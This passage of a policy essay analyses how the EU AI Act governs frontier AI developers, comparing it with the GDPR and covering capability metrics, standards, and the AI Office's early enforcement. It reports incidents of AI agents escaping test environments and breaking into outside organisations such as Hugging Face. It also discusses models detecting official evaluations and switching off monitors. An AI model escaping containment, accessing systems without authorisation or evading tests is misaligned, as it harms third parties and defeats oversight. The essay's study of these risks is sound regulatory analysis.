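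The measure comes close to what a test-method standard needs, because it has a definition, a unit and a human comparison, but its recent history suggests that it would be hard to standardise. To find a model's limit, evaluators need tasks it cannot yet do reliably and skilled people to establish how long those tasks take. A 27-hour task occupies one person for more than three working days. The new tasks also have answers that evaluators can check, unlike much of the work in a research laboratory. METR finds that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, but a standard that used such tasks would have to specify who scores them and how.

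A time horizon measures ability, and a model with a long time horizon may be harmless. A regulator could use time horizons to decide which models need closer examination, but they would not show whether a model is safe enough.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they would measure the gap by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

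Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a text of *N* pieces, notes the probability *pᵢ* that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better prediction lowers the perplexity. The calculation takes little compute and produces a single figure that anyone with the same model and text can reproduce. It also avoids METR's difficulty with long tasks.

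Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, which can make it a much better agent without making it better at predicting the next piece of text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without crossing the limit.

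These objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. The exchange also suggests that a standards committee would struggle to agree on a standard today. A harmonised standard is supposed to record what experts already accept, but two of the leading developers disagree about how to measure capability, which should be easier than measuring risk.

### The time a standard takes

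Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to write and often more than five to update. The Commission gives a longer average of six years, which it estimates would fall to four under the new standardisation regulation it proposed in October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to examine the proposal.

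If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in three years and about ten thousandfold in four. These figures are not a forecast, because the trend may slow down and METR's tasks cover only some kinds of work. But even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, horizons would grow 16-fold in the four years a committee would take under the Commission's improved timetable.

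If a committee had started three years of work on a standard in March 2025, when models could manage tasks of about an hour, it would still have more than a year left. Any test it had chosen at the start for being just beyond the best models would already be far too easy.

Some clauses would go out of date more slowly. A threshold becomes obsolete first, followed by the test behind it once every new model gets full marks. A rule requiring a company to keep a register of its weights, or to tell the regulator how many attempts a model had at each task, could last for decades.

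### Methods first, thresholds later

That difference helps the case for early standards, because committees can standardise how companies test and report before anyone has set an acceptable level of risk. If every company had to state how many times it ran a test, which tools the model had and how much effort the testers put in, outsiders could compare models and notice when a company had made the test easy.

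A standard for measuring perplexity, for example, could specify the text, require that the model had not seen it in training, and calculate the result per byte, because different models split text into different pieces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures would then be comparable, and the committee would not have to agree with either company about limits.

Pouget and Zuhdi suggest technical reports as a quicker alternative to a full standard. The Commission's October proposal would let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is unfinished, according to EUbusiness. It would also let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. For frontier models, this could bring in groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, which Pouget and Zuhdi wanted CEN and CENELEC to consult. Such groups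 would add expertise, but they would also give a role to the companies with the most to gain from easy tests.

A standard on methods would have legal value because it could carry a presumption of conformity for some duties and not others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols", so a standard could create a presumption that they had met that duty, but not the duty to mitigate risks. The AI Office would have to make clear that a company with this presumption had tested its model properly but might still have got poor results.

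IEEE 7001, an older standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, shows what outsiders would then have. It defines measurable levels of transparency for users, auditors and the public, but does not connect them to risk. A buyer can therefore find out which level a product reaches but gets little help in deciding which level is necessary. Pouget and Zuhdi consider this a weakness. Having these levels is still better than having none, because people who disagree can at least refer to the same ones.

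The stronger objection to starting now is that the Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published, and does not specify whether they could still rely on it for duties the standard left out. If the Commission kept the less demanding definition of "state of the art" that it uses for high-risk systems, a modest standard could replace a stricter Code and give companies more protection in a dispute. The Commission would need to address this in its request, for example by limiting the standard to test methods and reporting and stating that the Code continues to apply to everything else.

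### A revised Code or common specifications

The AI Office can revise the Code without involving a standards body. The first version took less than a year to write, and a new one could add the reporting rules above or a common protocol for each compulsory risk. As before, the Commission and the AI Board would assess whether it was adequate. But it would carry no presumption of conformity, and companies could decline to sign. Adding a threshold that several developers thought too strict might improve the Code but reduce the number of signatories.

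Common specifications would have more legal force. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes them in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* as European implementing acts, which the Commission adopts as binding law. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, they can cover the duties of GPAI providers, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. A company that does not must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

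The Commission may adopt them only if it has first requested a harmonised standard and the request has failed in one of four ways:

- no standards body accepted it
- the bodies missed the deadline
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standards do not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also not already reference a standard on the same duties, and the Commission must not expect such a reference within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. If a suitable harmonised standard appears later, the Commission must repeal the specifications it replaces.

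The Commission has chosen not to request a standard for frontier models, so it has not met the first condition and cannot use its fallback. It could regain that option by requesting a standard with a short deadline. Its 2025 request for high-risk standards allowed ten weeks, which suggests that it is willing to set unrealistic deadlines. But a deadline that nobody could meet would look like a pretext, and member states might object in the committee.

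The Commission has become more interested in common specifications generally. EUbusiness' summary of its October proposal describes them as a "targeted fallback measure". For high-risk systems, however, the Commission is preparing guidelines as its fallback, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending the tool to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also considers the copyright question unresolved. If the Commission wanted to reuse a test protocol from an international standard, it would have to reconcile the owner's rights with the public's right to read the law.

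One advantage of common specifications is that the Commission would choose the threshold. It has a better claim than a technical committee to decide how much risk the public should bear, because it answers to the European Parliament and needs the member states' support. It has also written a precise specification before, for HIV tests. But the drafters could set a required score for those tests because laboratories already knew how to measure a test's accuracy. If the Commission set an acceptable probability of loss of control now, the AI Office would have no way to check whether a model was below it.

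## How does supervising a few AI developers differ from supervising every data controller?

When a law contains no threshold, a lot depends on who judges compliance. The GDPR applies to millions of organisations (Eurostat counts more than 30 million businesses in the EU), and national authorities share supervision. Article 55 of the AI Act probably applies to about a dozen companies, all supervised by the AI Office.

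| | GDPR | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations bound | Millions | Probably about a dozen |
| Supervisors | National authorities in 27 countries | The AI Office |
| Staff | Roughly 300 at the French authority alone | More than 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million for breaches of Articles 25 and 32; 4% or €20 million for breaches of the basic principles | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
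| Strongest order | Ban on processing the data | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Compensation for victims | Yes | None under the Act itself |

For the duties most alike in the two laws, the AI Act's maximum fines are higher than the GDPR's. A developer with inadequate security risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, whereas a controller that breaches only Article 32 of the GDPR risks up to 2%. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the 3% with the GDPR's top rate of 4% and concludes that the AI Act's fines are lower. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

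### One office instead of 27 authorities

The AI Office has many more staff per company than any data protection authority. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which may be the same unit counted differently. With either 36 or 40 staff, the unit has about three people per frontier developer. The French data protection authority has one employee for every 10,000 or more businesses.

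Three people per developer is still not many. If the 36 people divided their time equally among 12 developers and the Code's four compulsory risks, less than one person would work on each developer's cyberattack risk. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

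The AI Office can also get outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Commission says the panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising it on how to evaluate models.

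Christoph expects a single supervisor to avoid the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. Frontier developers should at least avoid conflicting official views like those telecoms companies received on changing passwords. But a conflict between authorities can also reveal that one of them is wrong. If the AI Office misjudges how securely a company should contain its agents, no second authority will decide similar cases differently, and the mistake will apply to every developer until somebody challenges it in court.

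The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and conducts the EU's trade policy. Most frontier developers are American, and the Commission is trying to persuade the US government to agree to global AI rules. The Commission might therefore have reasons unrelated to a company's safety measures to be lenient with it.

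Victims also have a smaller role under the AI Act. The CJEU explained "appropriate" security in the Bulgarian case because a victim had sued. The Act gives individuals no comparable right to compensation, so the courts probably can't interpret Article 55 until a developer contests a Commission decision.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office had trouble getting information before its powers applied. In March 2026 one of its officials said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even the training data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

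Since 2 August 2026 a company can no longer refuse without risking a fine. Christoph describes three powers, which the AI Office can use in order of severity:

- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92).
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

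If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. Christoph puts the maximum fine for such refusals at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act lists them under the same 3% limit as other infringements.

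A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office's first formal requests for information, dated 24 August, went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

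Not all of these companies had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that only some developers of the most advanced models received them, while more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow the copyright rules. This fits what Mätzler says about extra Article 55 questions for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

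- how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Code leaves providers a lot of discretion on all three subjects. Developers can learn from the questions what the AI Office is examining. But as far as Virkkunen described the questions, they do not indicate how much security or monitoring the office would accept, so a developer that answers in detail may still not know whether its answer was good enough.

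By the time the AI Office sent these requests, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents mainly concern the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, since loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the Code's compulsory risks. They also raise a question about the duty to protect the model and its infrastructure, because a thief may be able to break into a test environment that failed to contain an agent.

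Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews account that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

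On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

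Christoph suggests the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a guide to the likely pace of enforcement. Its main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. At the same pace, no developer would be fined before August 2027. That wait would still be short compared with the one for the CJEU's first ruling on security under the GDPR.

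### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have an answer to both investigations, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this work. Scannell says the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and considers it a stretch to say that an escaped agent has been "put into service". His argument is strong on the wording alone, because a company that loses control of a model hasn't offered it to anybody.

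A Commission official replied, also through Euronews, that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

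The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This seems to help the Commission, but an escape does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as a way of gathering data about a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was not trying to find out how its agents would behave on Hugging Face's computers.

More broadly, the Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might itself count as placing it on the market. The Act could then apply to a test from which nothing escaped. The Commission said it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and said the Act would need updating if the exemption were that wide.

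The models the agents were running on also matter. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, while The Next Web reports that one of them was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before a release. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, but a cautious company might do so without accepting that it had to.

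Stanciuc describes a less ambitious approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office would probably have a stronger case if it started from a model that the company later released, because it would not have to claim authority over the test itself. Any such model needs a risk assessment, and an assessment that ignored an escape during testing would be hard to defend.

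Data controllers cannot make a similar argument. A clinic that tests new software on real patients' records is processing personal data, so Article 32 of the GDPR applies from the first day of the test.

### When is it worth writing a precise rule?

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave an economic reason why a dozen companies may need less precise law than millions do. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he calls a law a rule if lawmakers decide its content before people act, and a standard if a court or regulator decides it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Article 32 of the GDPR is a standard in this sense. A harmonised standard, despite its name, is closer to a rule because it is meant to settle details in advance.

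A precise rule takes more work to write than an open duty, because lawmakers have to study the subject and choose the limit, but it takes less work to apply. Under an open duty, each driver has to guess what speed is excessive, and a judge has to decide afterwards. Lawmakers write the law once, while the work of applying it recurs with every case. Precision is therefore worth the effort when a law will apply often to similar cases. If a situation is rare, lawmakers may spend years on a rule that hardly anybody needs.

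Suppose that a precise rule costs *F* euros more to write than an open duty, that people apply it *n* times a year, that it saves *s* euros each time, and that it stays up to date for *T* years. The rule is worth writing if

*n* × *s* × *T* > *F*.

In this invented example, a precise rule would cost €20 million more to write in either field, and each organisation applies the law once a year.

| | Medical practices | Frontier developers |
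|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 100,000 | 12 |
| Yearly cost of applying an open duty, each | €2,000 | €1 million |
| Yearly cost of applying a precise rule, each | €200 | €200,000 |
| Total saved by the rule in a year | €180 million | €9.6 million |
| Time needed to recover €20 million | About six weeks | About two years and one month |

The rule for medical practices is an easy choice, because a requirement for personal accounts and off-site backups could stay useful for a decade and its savings would exceed its cost before the first summer. The rule for developers has to stay up to date for more than two years to recover its cost. A pass mark in a test of AI agents probably would not last that long, but a requirement to register every copy of the model weights might.

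The result depends on both how many organisations the law covers and how often they apply it. If each developer had to apply the duty to five new models a year, a precise rule could save up to €48 million a year and recover its cost in five months. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a developer could reuse much of its first analysis for the next four models. Still, the small number of developers is a weaker argument for open wording than it first appears.

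The cases a rule covers also have to be similar. The practices in the example all keep patient records, so one rule could fit most of them, but the GDPR also covers bakeries, banks and social networks. If only 5,000 organisations handled data in some unusual way, a rule written for them would save €9 million a year and take more than two years to pay for itself, about as long as the rule for developers, so an open duty makes sense for them. Kaplow's argument therefore supports precise minimum requirements for common situations and an open duty for the rest, whereas Article 32 applies the same open wording to everyone. The argument justifies the open wording of Article 55 better than that of Article 32.

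Kaplow also noted that someone who finds legal advice too expensive may act without learning what the law requires. A small practice might well do this to save the €2,000. A frontier developer can afford lawyers, so open wording is less likely to leave it ignorant of its duties, although the lawyers may not know the answer either.

Decisions in individual cases gradually turn an open-ended duty into something like a rule, as GDPR fines have done for basic safeguards. The AI Office will have far fewer cases than data protection authorities do, perhaps only one or two on the containment of agents in the next few years. But it can explain its view to most of the companies concerned at a single meeting, as it did with marginal-risk clauses in the Signatory Taskforce, whereas a data protection authority could not invite every clinic. Such meetings are an easy way to make a duty clearer, but the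 public learns less from them than from published decisions.

### Who decides what counts as compliance?

In Kaplow's account, a court or regulator decides what an open duty means. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the organisations bound by a law often decide this first. Edelman studied US laws that prohibited discrimination at work without specifying how employers should prevent it. Employers responded with visible measures, such as written policies, complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which lawyers and personnel managers spread from company to company. Judges then began to accept the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked.

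Edelman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,024 opinions from US federal courts in discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. *When Organizations Rule* (2011) found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. The study shows a change in how judges reasoned, but not how many of the employers were discriminating.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies appoint privacy officers, fill in impact assessments, train staff and buy compliance software, all of which leave records they can show a regulator. Waldman argues that companies can end up doing these things instead of protecting people. For example, an engineer may fill in the impact assessment for an app that collects every user's location without changing the app.

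The GDPR's history supports this only in part. Most professionals Klymenko and colleagues surveyed shared Waldman's suspicion that a company can look compliant without protecting privacy. But the CJEU wants judges to look beyond written policies, and France Travail was fined despite its thorough impact assessments. At least after a breach, European authorities have given paperwork less weight than the American judges did. Companies that never have a breach, or never report one, may get away with much more.

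Frontier developers have more influence over what the law requires than data controllers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for managing severe risks before the AI Act came into force, and the Code then required its signatories to have one. The Code also defines best practice as the methods that these providers accept. Individual hospitals and shops had no comparable role in deciding how passwords should be stored.

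The Code's definition of best practice is a problem if the whole industry is careless. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. If every developer contained its agents badly, bad containment would be best practice in the Code's sense. The AI Office could answer that the Code's state of the art is a higher standard, but it would largely have to learn from the same developers what better containment looks like.

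The AI Office can also compare every company it supervises, which data protection authorities cannot do because they supervise too many. Suppose 11 developers say that testing agents on computers cut off from the internet is impractical, but a twelfth has been doing it for a year. The AI Office can ask the 11 what makes their tests different. Competitors have some reason to supply such evidence, since a company that has paid for strong security would like its rivals to pay for it too. But they may also all prefer a low standard, and a dozen companies can agree on one much more easily than a million can.

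Edelman's argument about the content of the duty therefore seems stronger for frontier AI, because the developers supply most of the methods the AI Office will use to judge them. The argument about empty paperwork may be weaker, because the AI Office has about three people per developer and can read what a company submits and ask about it, which no authority could do for every data controller.

### Checking what companies declare

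A model report is of limited use if nobody can check whether it is true. In November 2026, three non-profit organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these, including declarations about how much computing power a company has used and the results of its evaluations.

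A company that reported too little training compute could stay below the Act's threshold and escape the duties. A favourable test result can allow a company to release a model under its own criteria. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help with a cyberattack and reports a success rate of 4%. If the testers gave the model ten minutes and no tools, an attacker with a week and a full set of tools might do much better. The Code does not allow such limited testing, but a reader of the report cannot repeat the test.

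In the letter, the campaigners also ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They offer no evidence that any company has made a false declaration, but a supervisor that relied only on declarations would struggle to find any.

The AI Office could check some claims by running its own evaluations under Article 92. These are reliable only if the company cannot recognise the official test and change how the model behaves. The Commission has drafted a rule that would let it require providers to switch off logging that could track its evaluations, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed in its April comments on the draft. The rule would address interference by the company but would not prevent a model from detecting the test by itself.

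Data protection authorities also depend on declarations, since they cannot inspect millions of controllers. But when they investigate, they can often test those declarations with ordinary skills. An expert can check whether a clinic has encrypted its database, for example. By contrast, verifying that an AI model will not try to leave its test environment is a research problem, and its developer usually has more computing power and more experienced researchers than the AI Office.

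### What a mistake costs

A mistake about "appropriate" security can seriously harm the people in the database. Someone whose employer learns about their psychiatric treatment cannot make it secret again. But the harm usually has a predictable limit, the controller can pay compensation, and the authority can order better security for the remaining data. If all 12,000 patients in the earlier example suffered €500 of harm, the total would be €6 million. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 32 is at least €10 million, so the possible fine is roughly in proportion to the harm.

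Fines alone may give a developer too little reason to prevent a very large accident with a frontier model. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes €200 billion of damage. The expected damage is €2 billion a year. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so even if the AI Office always imposed it, the expected fine would be only €15 million a year. A developer that considered only the fine would spend far too little on prevention. Real companies have stronger incentives because they also fear losing customers, facing lawsuits and harming people, but no company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay for €200 billion of damage.

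Some mistakes also cannot be corrected. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market at all, which conflicts with Christoph's account of Article 93. Scannell's other point, that a model may remain available on the internet whatever the AI Office orders, is harder to answer. If a company has published the weights or a thief has copied them, the order will not remove the copies other people already have.

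Supervision after the event can still work if early failures are small, somebody notices them and the supervisor acts before a larger one occurs. The Hugging Face attack was small compared with the disasters the Act is meant to prevent. "We got lucky this time", Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web. The attack showed the whole industry that agents could leave a test environment, and regulators could use it to demand better containment.

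Supervision is weakest at noticing incidents. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Scientific Panel's experts worried that many incidents might go unreported. Hugging Face could at least detect that someone had attacked it, but if an agent only switched off a monitor inside its own company's network, that company might be the only one able to detect it.

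Acting in time is also difficult. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. At the pace METR measured, time horizons would have more than doubled over that period. A new incident, involving OpenAI's models and a German website, had come to light by early September, according to MLex.

Stricter supervision before release would reduce this risk, but it could also lead to mistakes. If an authority demands too much from a clinic, one clinic wastes €50,000. If the AI Office wrongly holds back a model, it could delay useful work by millions of people and thousands of companies that build products on it. The AI Office could lift such an order once it realised the mistake, but it could not undo the theft of a model's weights or a successful attack on a power grid. This is a good reason to err on the side of caution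 where a model might cause irreversible harm, but not to hold back models whose likely failures a company can repair.

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate risks before anything goes wrong, so the AI Office can examine a released model before it causes damage. But if the Commission official's reading of the research exemption is right, the AI Office cannot enforce the Act against careless containment of a model still in testing until the model has escaped and affected the EU market.
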